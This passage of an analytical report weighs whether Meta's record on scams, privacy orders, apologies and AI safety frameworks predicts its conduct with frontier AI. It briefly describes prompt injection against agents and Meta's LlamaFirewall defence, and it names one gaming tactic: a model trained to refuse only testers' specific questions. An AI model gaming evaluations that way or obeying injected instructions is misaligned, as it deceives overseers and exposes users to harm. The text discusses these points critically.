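Legal liability for social media harms reached Meta late, and the amount was modest for a company of its size. Meta had internal warnings about teenagers by 2019 but did not settle with the states until August 2026. Spread over ten years, the settlement costs Meta at most about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. An executive who expected this outcome in 2019 might still have decided that growth was worth it. AFP mentions the settlement directly after Zuckerberg's point about liability, and the comparison weakens his argument.

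Liability also deters less as the possible disaster grows, because Meta's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, which Mint puts at $1.7 trillion. Meanwhile, the reward for speed is immediate. In the August essay, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead over rivals "incredibly valuable".

Meta's handling of its Muse agent does support his argument. The company delayed the agent for several months to work on safety and security, and he wrote that "we didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." If his account is accurate, Meta accepted the delay without waiting for a court or a competitor to act.

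Three weeks before he wrote this, Meta had taken the opposite position on social media. In announcing its settlement with the states, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits for teenagers, because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta was probably right, and an AI model that refuses dangerous or sexual requests could lose users to a more permissive one in the same way. The Muse delay shows that Meta will sometimes hold back a release for safety, even if its rivals don't, when the flaw would have annoyed or exposed its own customers. It is much weaker evidence that Meta would act alone on safeguards its customers don't want.

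## What does Meta's spending on platform safety show?

Meta often responds to criticism of its platform record by saying that it has spent tens of billions of dollars on safety and has 40,000 people working on it. How much this should reassure us about its AI depends on what the spending achieved and what Meta did when safety started to cost it revenue.

### How much money, and how many people?

Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) put the company's total spending on platform safety since 2016 at more than $13 billion. It came out in September 2021, days after the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing Haugen's documents. By the day Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in January 2024, the total was over $20 billion, according to Meta's *Our Work to Help Provide Young People with Safe, Positive Experiences* (2024).

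In written answers to the Senate that April, Meta (2024) reported spending about $5 billion in 2021, $6 billion in 2022 and $5 billion in 2023. Adding only the last two to the $13 billion gives $24 billion, so "more than $20 billion" was, if anything, low. It is harder to explain why Meta's head of public policy for Canada told a parliamentary committee in October 2024 that the company had invested "more than $50 billion" since 2016 (openparliament.ca, 2024). At the earlier rate, the total would have been around $30 billion by then. Even if the figure was in Canadian dollars, it would be about US$36 billion. The official may have misspoken.

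Meta told the Senate that its revenue in 2023 was $134 billion, so the $5 billion it spent on safety that year was 3.7% of revenue. In 2022, when revenue was about $117 billion, the share was about 5.1%. Meta rounded these figures, so the real drop could be smaller, but safety spending seems to have fallen as a share of revenue in a year when revenue grew and Meta laid off staff.

It's hard to tell what the money covers. Senator Richard Durbin asked for the budget for fighting child sexual exploitation, and Meta replied that it doesn't divide its safety budget that way because the same tools fight several kinds of abuse. That explanation is plausible, but it means outsiders see only one large total. In its reply, Meta didn't define "safety and security" or mention an outside audit, and its audited income statement has no separate line for this spending. Meta (2025) also reports spending more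 than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, and it is unclear whether the two totals overlap.

Durbin also asked how many employees worked on trust and safety. Meta answered that it had around 40,000 "people", including content reviewers, engineers and security experts. Some of them are outside contractors who moderate content, according to Arise News' *Facebook Spent $13bn on Safety And Security Since 2016*. Meta didn't say how many, but the number is probably large. Meta had 75,945 employees in June 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. If all 40,000 were employees, more than half the company would work on safety.

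The growth in staff is more impressive than the total. Meta says it went from 10,000 people to 20,000 by 2018 and 35,000 by 2020, which is a serious response to the scandals of those years. The growth then stopped at 40,000, the figure Meta gave in both 2021 and 2024. That figure may soon be out of date, because Meta said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside moderation companies, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*. By June, language models had replaced about half of its manual moderation requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Rối loạn bên trong bộ phận kiểm duyệt nội dung của Meta*.

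Moderation could improve even with fewer moderators. Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations. In *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), employees describe "skeleton teams" and software that removes legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English. Neither account is conclusive, because Meta ran the tests itself and the employees may be worried about their jobs.

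The spending alone should hardly change a forecast about AI. Advertisers don't want their products shown next to graphic violence, and the law requires some moderation, so a company with three billion users would have to spend billions even if it managed risk badly. Meta can also reverse its commitments, as it did in January 2025 when it ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hate speech.

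### What did the money buy?

The best evidence in Meta's favor is its work against covert influence operations, in which governments or political groups use networks of fake accounts to manipulate public debate. Facebook had removed more than 150 of these operations by September 2021, and Meta's *Preventing Election Interference* gives a later total of over 200 networks. Finding these networks takes skilled investigators because their operators try hard to hide, and removing them earns Meta no obvious revenue. Few companies could have found 200, although the count doesn't show how many Meta missed.

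In the third quarter of 2025, Meta also sent over 2 million child abuse reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. More than 486,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. A high total can mean that Meta searches thoroughly, that a lot of abuse happens on its apps, or both, so it would be unfair to treat it simply as evidence against Meta.

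Meta (2026) says it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and took down 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres. Both advertisement figures exclude scams that Meta didn't remove, so they don't measure how much fraud reached users.

### What was Meta willing to lose?

Meta had its own estimates of how much fraud got through. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces a series of reports that Reuters published in late 2025 on internal Meta documents from the previous four years. One document from December 2024 estimated that Meta showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. Another projected that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of Meta's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. That is roughly three times what Meta said it spent on all safety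 and security in 2023.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to provide a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. User reports are better evidence than a count of removals because they should fall when less fraud gets through, but they could also fall because users give up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about fraudsters' messages.

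The documents also describe how Meta limited its enforcement. Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If they were less certain but still suspected fraud, it charged the advertiser more for ads. Stone said these higher prices reduced scam reports and slightly lowered Meta's revenue. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

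Some caution about revenue is reasonable, since aggressive filters also block honest businesses. The manager's limit covered those mistakes as well as real scams. But Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that it could have stopped much more fraud than it did. In 2024, about 19% of Meta's advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, according to a document that cites an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

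Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not establish exactly what Zuckerberg said. If Stone is right, Meta made a poor choice about where to use staff rather than a decision to accept fraud for money. Either way, Meta had the skill and a method that worked, so a forecaster should ask why it stopped using that method.

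Meta faced a similar choice over whether to verify the identity of every advertiser. Its staff estimated that this would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. They also thought Meta could do it in any country within six weeks. Meta chose a "reactive only" policy, verifying all advertisers only where the law required it. Taiwan required it and set a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and Meta complied. Its systems then showed more of the advertisements blocked there to people in other countries. Stone replied that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from verified advertisers.

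Japan's regulators were also considering compulsory verification, and they judged Meta partly by searching its public library of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which words people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this removed the advertisements from Meta's apps as well as from the library, so it protected some users. But it also made the searches a much worse measure of how much fraud remained. An AI developer could do the same by training a model to refuse the specific dangerous questions outside testers ask but still answer similar ones.

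Other platforms also carry scams, but some evidence suggests that Meta's rivals did better. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and says it has now checked more than 90% of them. In April 2025, Meta internally reviewed forums where fraudsters trade advice and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-scam losses in 2023, more than twice as much as all other social platforms combined. Meta's size explains part of that difference, and nobody has leaked a comparable set of documents from Google.

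Most of these decisions date from 2023 to 2025, too late to serve as earlier conduct for predicting Meta's AI record, but they show how the company weighed safety against revenue while it was building its AI. They fit the explanation that advertising is to blame, and they give some support to the explanation that Zuckerberg is, because the plans went to him. In October 2024, executives showed him a "moderate" approach to scams. The executives then settled on reducing the share of revenue from scams and banned goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027.

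### Who checks a new product?

Meta is also changing how it looks for risks before a launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an NPR report based on internal documents, describes a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a new feature before it could reach billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default.

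Letting the product team confirm its own compliance seems more worrying than letting an AI read the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that the company judges these teams partly on how quickly they launch, and that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises". Katie Harbath, who spent a decade on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She said a company that wants both speed and quality will need to use more AI and have people check it.

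Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and that it audits them. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people. A Meta executive later told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the new process would send flagged issues to people and would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. These subjects are sensitive, though many decisions within them may be routine.

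In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that technology could now handle routine decisions. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* puts the number at more than 100 people. By March 2026 AI was doing a first pass of risk reviews "in most cases", according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* by Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products. Protti (2026) wrote that the company carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year and wants manual work to be "the fallback — not the default".

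Protti doesn't say whether Meta has reached 90%, or how many launches a person examines first. He says the system finds problems earlier and applies rules more consistently, which is believable, since tired reviewers miss things. Meta could test this by giving the AI old proposals that later caused harm and checking whether it catches more of the problems than human reviewers did. Without such a comparison, the automation is a reason to be less confident that Meta's past reviews predict its future ones, which could be better or worse.

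### Which skills carry over to AI?

Of what Meta has gained from its platform safety work, its knowledge of attackers probably carries over best to frontier AI. Scam centres and state propagandists can use language models to write their messages, and investigators who have tracked them for years will recognise some of their habits.

Meta's experience monitoring social media for abuse also applies when people use an AI model on its own servers. The company can look for thousands of accounts requesting variations on the same romantic message, much as it looks for networks of fake profiles. Someone who asks a few careful questions about growing a pathogen leaves no such pattern, so detecting the risk would require knowledge of biology.

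Meta also has staff who handle emergencies. Its *Privacy progress update* lists incident management and a "Privacy Red Team" among its standing functions. Practice at finding the cause of a failure, switching off a feature and telling regulators should help in the first hours of an AI incident, if Meta still runs the model itself.

Content moderation doesn't teach people how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Testers need to know which steps in making a weapon are hard and how to bring out a model's full abilities. Securing unreleased weights is more like protecting users' data, so Meta's security engineers already have some relevant experience. But a spy or dishonest employee needs to copy the weights only once, and a team that catches fake accounts after they appear has little practice at preventing theft.

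How Meta divides scarce resources is more relevant to catastrophic risk than how much it spends on moderation. According to a planning document for the first half of 2023 that Reuters saw, Meta was putting so much into virtual reality and AI that it ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers and "keep the lights on". Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company has since substantially increased the number of people working on scam advertising. In frontier AI, the people who test a model need the same expensive chips as the people who train the next one, so Meta will again have to choose how much to give each group.

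## What do Meta's repeated apologies do to its credibility?

Much of the safety work Meta pays for began after a scandal, when Zuckerberg apologised and promised to do better. He first apologised publicly for Facebook in 2006, so there has been plenty of time to see whether the company keeps such promises.

### Five apologies

| Episode | What Zuckerberg admitted | What he or the company promised | Did they keep the promise? |
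|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed, 2006 | Facebook had explained the feature badly and given users too little control | Settings to choose which actions friends would see | Yes, within days |
| Beacon, 2007 | Facebook had built the feature badly and was slow to fix it | Sharing only with permission, and a way to turn Beacon off | Yes, and Facebook closed Beacon in 2009 after a lawsuit |
| Federal privacy settlement, 2011 | "A bunch of mistakes", but not the regulator's allegations | Accurate privacy claims, users' consent and outside assessments | No, according to the regulator in 2019 |
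| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 | A breach of trust, and his own mistake | An investigation of suspicious apps, warnings to affected users and less data for apps | Partly: apps get less data, but a jury found that Facebook misled people about its response |
| Senate hearing, 2024 | No specific fault | More investment so that no other family would suffer in the same way | Too vague to check |

News Feed gathered what a user's friends did on Facebook onto one page. Beacon showed friends what a user had bought on other websites, and one man's wife learned from it that he had bought her a ring. In both cases Facebook could keep its promise by adding a setting, and users could see whether the setting worked. In 2011 and 2018 the company promised slower work that outsiders couldn't see, and it kept those promises much less well. Five episodes are too few to establish a rule, but the difference makes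 sense, because a broken promise is easier to hide when the work happens inside the company.

At the hearing in January 2024, Senator Hawley pressed Zuckerberg to apologise to parents who blamed social media for harm to their children. Zuckerberg turned to them and said he was sorry for what they had been through, but he didn't say that Meta had caused any of it. That September he told the podcast *Acquired* that Facebook had made a serious political mistake by accepting blame for problems it hadn't caused. He may be right about some of those problems, but his remark makes it hard to know which of his apologies he still stands by.

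### A promise the government could enforce

Facebook's 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a better test of the company's credibility than an apology because the government could punish the company for breaking it. The FTC's eight-count complaint alleged that Facebook had made friend lists public even for users who had hidden them, and that it had put a "verified" badge on apps it had checked no more carefully than others. Facebook settled without admitting the allegations.

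The order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting how well it protected users' information, and required it to get users' consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed. Facebook also had to pay for an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

According to the FTC's 2019 complaint, Facebook began breaking the order within months. Four months after the order became final, Facebook removed a notice on its main privacy page that told users their friends' apps could collect their data, but the apps kept collecting it. In April 2014 it announced an end to the practice but gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that some kept their access until June 2018. Cambridge Analytica's data was collected the same way while the order was in force.

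An outside assessment by the accounting firm PwC missed the problem, concluding that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough in the two years to February 2017. Facebook had learned during that period, in December 2015, that Cambridge Analytica had the data, according to CNA's *Judge orders Meta to pay US$25 bn to New Mexico*. An AI developer's outside evaluators could miss something just as important if they mainly check whether the right procedures exist.

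The $5 billion penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it didn't change the company's business model. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the 2019 finding is the regulator's conclusion, not a court's.

A stricter order took effect in April 2020. It requires Zuckerberg to certify compliance himself, a board committee of independent directors to oversee privacy, and the company to review the privacy risks of new products before launch. Meta is now automating much of that review.

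In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had again failed to keep its privacy promises. It said Meta had misled parents about Messenger Kids, where a flaw let unapproved contacts into group chats. Facebook had also promised in 2018 to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user hadn't used the app for three months, but some apps kept their access until mid-2020. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18. It also proposed to stop Meta from launching new products, presumably including chatbots, until its outside assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the FTC's order.

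This case is weaker than the one in 2019. Most of the conduct came before the new order took effect, and Facebook itself disclosed the problem with inactive apps in July 2020, estimating that about 5,000 developers had received data they shouldn't have. Meta called the proposal a political stunt and went to court, but a federal judge refused to block the proceeding in November 2023. Meta filed its formal response in April 2024. The FTC doesn't appear to have made a final decision, so the 2020 order still applies without the proposed changes.

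Washington State had a similar experience on a smaller scale. In 2018 Facebook paid $238,000 to settle a lawsuit over its failure to keep records of who paid for political ads. The company kept running such ads without the required information, according to the state Attorney General's Office, which sued again in 2020. A judge fined Meta nearly $25 million in 2022.

### The investigation Zuckerberg promised in 2018

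After the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Zuckerberg promised to investigate every app that had collected large amounts of data before the 2014 changes, and to tell users whose data an app had misused. According to court papers reported in *Facebook must disclose app records for Massachusetts probe, judge rules* (Stempel, 2020), Facebook had suspended 69,000 apps by September 2019, mostly because their developers didn't cooperate. It had found that about 10,000 of these might have misused data. From outside, this looked like a serious effort.

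New Mexico, which had sued in 2021, argued that it wasn't. The trial began in Santa Fe in September 2026, separately from the state's child-safety case. A former employee testified that pressure to finish and executives' anger over the cost had weakened the investigation (Salvatore, 2026, *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*). An expert witness said that Facebook had closed inquiries into dubious developers without taking action (Salvatore, 2026, *Facebook Third-Party Apps Took User Data, Jury Told*).

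On 25 September the jury found that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive. Nine of the 26 concerned the company's response to Cambridge Analytica (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). Judge Francis Mathew later described the promised investigation as "willfully ineffective" (Engadget, *Meta ordered to cough up $25 billion in New Mexico privacy case*). He noted in his order that Facebook had told users about only two apps that misused data, out of thousands (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*).

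Other statements in the case are weaker evidence of dishonesty. Cato Institute's *Your Speech Will Pay for New Mexico's $25 Billion Meta Penalty* objects that the verdict treats imperfect moderation as deception. In one statement that jurors found deceptive, Zuckerberg said Facebook took down harmful misinformation when it saw it, but admitted that it made mistakes and didn't catch everything. No company could enforce a rule perfectly across billions of posts, so imperfect enforcement doesn't by itself mean that anyone lied. The jury did consider the statements separately, and it rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing some harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19, according to KRWG's *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (2026).

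A promise to investigate apps and warn users is much more specific, and Facebook could have kept it. The verdict on that promise also covers different conduct from the original Cambridge Analytica scandal, because the nine statements were about how Facebook described its own clean-up, not what it had let a developer do.

Mathew also quoted Zuckerberg's private messages. When Facebook was about to change its privacy settings, Zuckerberg wrote, "Give them a chance to change their privacy settings but obviously don't encourage it." The message gives some support to critics who attribute Meta's record to Zuckerberg himself, though it concerns how to present a setting, not whether to lie about one.

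### How the penalty reached $25 billion

The jury counted violations by adding up the likely audience of each deceptive statement. For each of 11 statements that appeared in major news outlets, jurors used 2.1 million people, roughly the state's population. For each of 15 statements made through Facebook's own channels, such as its newsroom and earnings calls, they used 1,386,648, an estimate of the state's Facebook users in 2020. The total was 43,899,720 violations.

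State law allows up to $5,000 per violation, or about $219.5 billion in total. The judge thought the maximum was justified because the deception was wilful, lasted for years and involved senior leaders, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'*. But on 21 October he reduced the total to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta for no more than $3.45 billion.

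The jury did not find that anyone in New Mexico had seen the statements or been harmed by them, as Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson pointed out at a hearing reported in Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Facebook estimated that Cambridge Analytica might have received data on 348,472 people in the state, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. Mathew's order puts the number whose data reached any app linked to misuse at 1.1 million or more. The 26 statements matter far more for predicting Meta's conduct than the 43.9 million violations, which mostly reflect New Mexico's population.

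Meta says it will appeal, and calls the case "a tax on speech". By early November, no filing had been reported. Torrez, the state's attorney general, thinks an appeal could take three or four years, and the penalty accrues interest in the meantime at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day. Mathew has not yet decided whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants, according to Hendricks.

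A higher court could drastically cut the $25 billion penalty and still agree that Facebook deceived people. It could also decide that the First Amendment protects some of the statements, which would weaken the critics' case more. Even the full penalty is less than half of Meta's profit for the first nine months of 2026 (Teleamazonas, *El año negro de Meta*, 2026).

### What experiments have found about apologies

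The largest experiment on corporate apologies involved 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had arrived late. Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir describe it in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022). Customers who had a late ride later spent 5% to 10% less with Uber than similar customers who hadn't.

The researchers randomly assigned Uber customers to eight groups. Some got no apology, and others were emailed a basic apology, one that admitted Uber had fallen short, or one that promised to do better. Half the groups also got a $5 coupon. An apology alone did little to restore customers' spending, and the coupon worked better than any wording. For customers who had several late rides, repeated apologies could be worse than none. Promising to do better could also backfire, probably because it set a standard that Uber then failed to meet.

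A late taxi is much less serious than a privacy scandal, and an Uber customer can switch to a rival more easily than a Facebook user can leave the site her friends use. The experiment measured spending, which isn't quite the same as trust. But its size and random assignment make it unusually good evidence that customers notice when a company keeps apologising for the same thing.

People also react differently to incompetence and dishonesty. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues showed students a video of a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return in a previous job. Some students heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had broken them on purpose to please a client. In each version she either apologised or denied responsibility. Apologising restored more trust than denial when she was accused of ignorance,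 but less when she was accused of dishonesty.

Kim's explanation is that people expect a competent person to make mistakes occasionally, but think an honest person wouldn't cheat even once, so admitting to cheating damages trust more than expressing regret can repair it. But in a second experiment, when evidence of guilt later emerged, people trusted the accused more if she had apologised than if she had denied everything.

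In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow tested whether trust can recover over time. Volunteers played a money game for seven rounds. In each round, a volunteer could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing the money tripled it, but the volunteer had to hope that the partner would return a fair share. The researchers controlled the partner's moves, making the partner selfish in the early rounds and reliable later. Volunteers gradually began to trust the partner again, and did so faster if the partner promised to change. If the partner had also lied about what it would do, the volunteers' trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and several fair rounds.

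When Zuckerberg apologised to Congress in April 2018, he said that Facebook hadn't taken "a broad enough view of our responsibility". He was admitting poor judgement, and Kim found that apologies work for that sort of failure. The New Mexico jury has now found that Facebook was also dishonest, partly about the repairs that were supposed to follow the apology. If people react to companies as Schweitzer's volunteers reacted to their partners, several years of good behaviour by Meta would restore only part of people's trust in it.

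These experiments measured how people react, which can be unreasonable. Someone who wants to predict Meta's conduct needs to know whether a company that apologises is more likely to change.

### Why a cheap apology carries little information

Companies that intend to change usually apologise after a scandal, but so do companies that only want the story to go away. In a hypothetical example, suppose half of all companies reform after a scandal. If 90% of those companies apologise, and 80% of the others do too, an apology raises the chance of reform from 50% to only 53%.

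Giving up something valuable is better evidence of reform than an apology. If 60% of reforming companies abandon a profitable practice before anyone forces them to, but only 20% of other companies do, seeing a company do this raises the chance that it is reforming from 50% to 75%. Economists call such an act a costly signal because a company that doesn't mean to change would usually find it too expensive to imitate.

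Meta's delay of its Muse agent is a signal of this kind if the delay was voluntary. The $25 billion penalty isn't one, because Meta didn't choose to pay it, but it could still make Meta more careful by making deception expensive.

The limits on teenagers' use that Meta announced in August 2026 are somewhere in between. They reduce the time some users spend on Meta's platforms, teenagers can't turn the daily limits off, and a court can enforce the agreement. But Meta accepted them during a trial, and it described them as building on its "longstanding efforts" without admitting that those efforts had fallen short.

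Settling without admitting fault isn't very informative either, so a forecaster should pay more attention to what changed afterwards.

### Reforms that lasted

Some of Meta's practices did change. The best example is that an app can no longer collect the data of a user's friends just because the user installs it, which was the method used in the Cambridge Analytica case. This was a sacrifice for the company, because outside developers had built businesses on that data and their apps helped make Facebook more useful. The change was slow to take full effect, as the FTC complained, but the company hasn't restored the old system, despite strong commercial reasons to let developers back in.

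Meta's lawyers told the New Mexico jury that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering evidence, according to KRWG. This is modest evidence that the reform worked, since the state was looking for deceptive statements as well as breaches. The 2020 disclosure about inactive apps also counts in Meta's favour, because Facebook found the problem itself and announced it when it could have fixed it quietly. This contradicts critics' prediction that Meta fixes problems only after outsiders expose them, although the company was under a federal order by then.

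Meta's reforms have been less secure when nobody enforces them. In 2021 Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Three years later it resumed a more limited use of the technology to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. The purpose was good, but Meta still relied on its own judgement in bringing the technology back.

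Outsiders can fairly easily check Facebook's reform of developers' access to friends' data, because any developer can try to collect the data and see that Facebook refuses. A promise to keep a dangerous AI model's weights on Meta's own servers would be similarly easy to check, since everyone would know if Meta published them. A promise to test a model thoroughly before release would be harder to check, like the 2018 investigation of apps, because the public learned how that investigation had gone only after a lawsuit and eight years.

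## What do Meta's safety tools and frameworks show?

Since 2023 Meta has released free tools for making AI safer, and since 2025 it has published rules for testing its most capable models. In April 2026 it began publishing the test results. Critics predicted that Meta's safety claims would be more favorable than independent measurements. These documents are a good test of that prediction because Meta had to decide how much unfavorable information to include.

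### The free tools

Llama Guard, which Meta first released in December 2023, is a language model that labels a user's message to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, it also identifies the kind of harm, such as violence or sexual content. A company that builds a chatbot can run Llama Guard alongside it and block whatever Llama Guard flags.

CyberSecEval, from the same month, is a set of tests that measure how often a model writes code with known security flaws and how often it agrees to help with cyberattacks. In the first round, which covered models from Meta and OpenAI, the more capable models tended to suggest more insecure code. Meta had therefore published a test that exposed a weakness in its own products.

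Later tools protect AI agents or test AI on cyber defence. LlamaFirewall guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. It scans incoming text and checks the agent's written reasoning for signs that the agent has been hijacked. Meta says it runs LlamaFirewall on its own models. AutoPatchBench tests whether an AI can repair security flaws, and CyberSOCEval, whose data the security company CrowdStrike hosts, tests defensive work.

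Organizations outside Meta use some of these tools. Nvidia built a safety classifier by training Llama Guard further, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a public collection of tests that includes CyberSecEval 2.

The tools help honest developers much more than they hinder attackers. Somebody who downloads an open model to write malware can leave Llama Guard switched off. Giving the tools away also makes Meta's models easier to build on, which benefits Meta whether or not it manages its own risks well. The tools are therefore weak evidence of how Meta will manage catastrophic risk, though they show that it employs people who know how to measure some of that risk.

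### How the framework works

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Meta and other developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Meta published the first version of its framework on 3 February 2025 and version 2 on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched Muse Spark.

Meta starts from the disasters it wants to prevent, which it calls catastrophic outcomes. Version 2 lists eight, including one in which people with little or moderate skill obtain a known biological or chemical weapon. For each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways a model could help cause it. Meta then works out which abilities a model would need and tests for them.

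In cybersecurity, for example, Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of them in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and can stop testing. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and will not release the model in that form until it has tested the model on harder tasks, such as breaking into a company-sized network without setting off an alarm.

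Meta handles loss of control, which it added in version 2, differently because nobody can list all the ways it might happen. Meta instead watches for two failures that could lead to loss of control. Its staff might become unable to judge a model's safety before release or to monitor the model afterwards.

| Risk level | When it applies in version 2 | Response in 2025 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
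| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Do not release | Deploy if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Further development alone could substantially contribute to one, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Stop | Continue only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower |

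Version 2 is stricter about what counts as dangerous. In 2025 the main standard was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so Meta could have argued that a model was acceptable because a rival's model offered the same help. Now the model only has to be a material factor in the scenario.

Version 2 is also more permissive about how Meta handles a critical model. Meta must still halt if it cannot make the model safe enough, but Meta itself decides when the safeguards are sufficient.

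The timing looks bad, because Muse Spark turned out to need the more permissive response. But the launch of a new model family is a sensible time to update the rules, and a ban on releasing any model with dangerous abilities, however good its safeguards, would be hard to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic release such models with safeguards too.

Meta's announcement of version 2 is rosier and less candid than the framework itself, which is a mild example of what critics predicted. The announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls version 2 "more rigorous" but does not mention that "Stop" and "Do not release" are gone. The change log at the back of the framework plainly records both changes, but it omits the justification that Meta promises for each modification.

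### New promises, and room to bend them

The most useful addition in version 2 is the preparedness report, in which Meta promises to publish its risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for release for each new frontier model. Meta must update the report after a major incident, or if it opens the weights of a model it first released closed. It also promises to publish a specification of how its models should behave and, "as appropriate", to give the authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Version 2 also adds the planned procedure for reporting breaches confidentially.

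Many of these commitments leave Meta much discretion. It does not commit to a fixed set of tests, which is reasonable while the science is young but also lets Meta drop an inconvenient test. For models at the "high" risk level, Meta promises controls to stop anyone stealing or tampering with the weights. But at the "critical" level, where a theft would be more dangerous, it promises this only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

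Meta names some pass marks. For instance, before release, a model with dangerous biological abilities must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% when testers try standard tricks to get around its safeguards. Outsiders can hold Meta to a number much more easily than to "sufficient" safeguards, though Meta calls these marks illustrative and may change them.

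### What SaferAI made of the first version

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study was done for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. All twelve scored low overall, from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

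Meta scored 75% for explaining how it decides whether to proceed with a model, the same as five other companies. It also scored 75%, the highest score, for explaining how it would include newly discovered risks in its assessments. It was weaker on governance, where it scored 15% against a median of 20%. Within governance, it scored 10% for its leaders' stated commitment to managing risk and zero for internal audit. OpenAI and five others also scored zero for internal audit, so that score does little to distinguish Meta from other companies.

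These scores measure what a company has written down, and as Stelling and colleagues point out, it may do more or less than that in practice. They rated only the 2025 version of Meta's framework. Version 2 seems to fix some of the faults they found by naming the officials responsible, specifying what Meta must report and protecting employees who complain. But every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and version 2 still doesn't state what probability of disaster Meta would consider too high.

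### Did Meta report bad news about Muse Spark?

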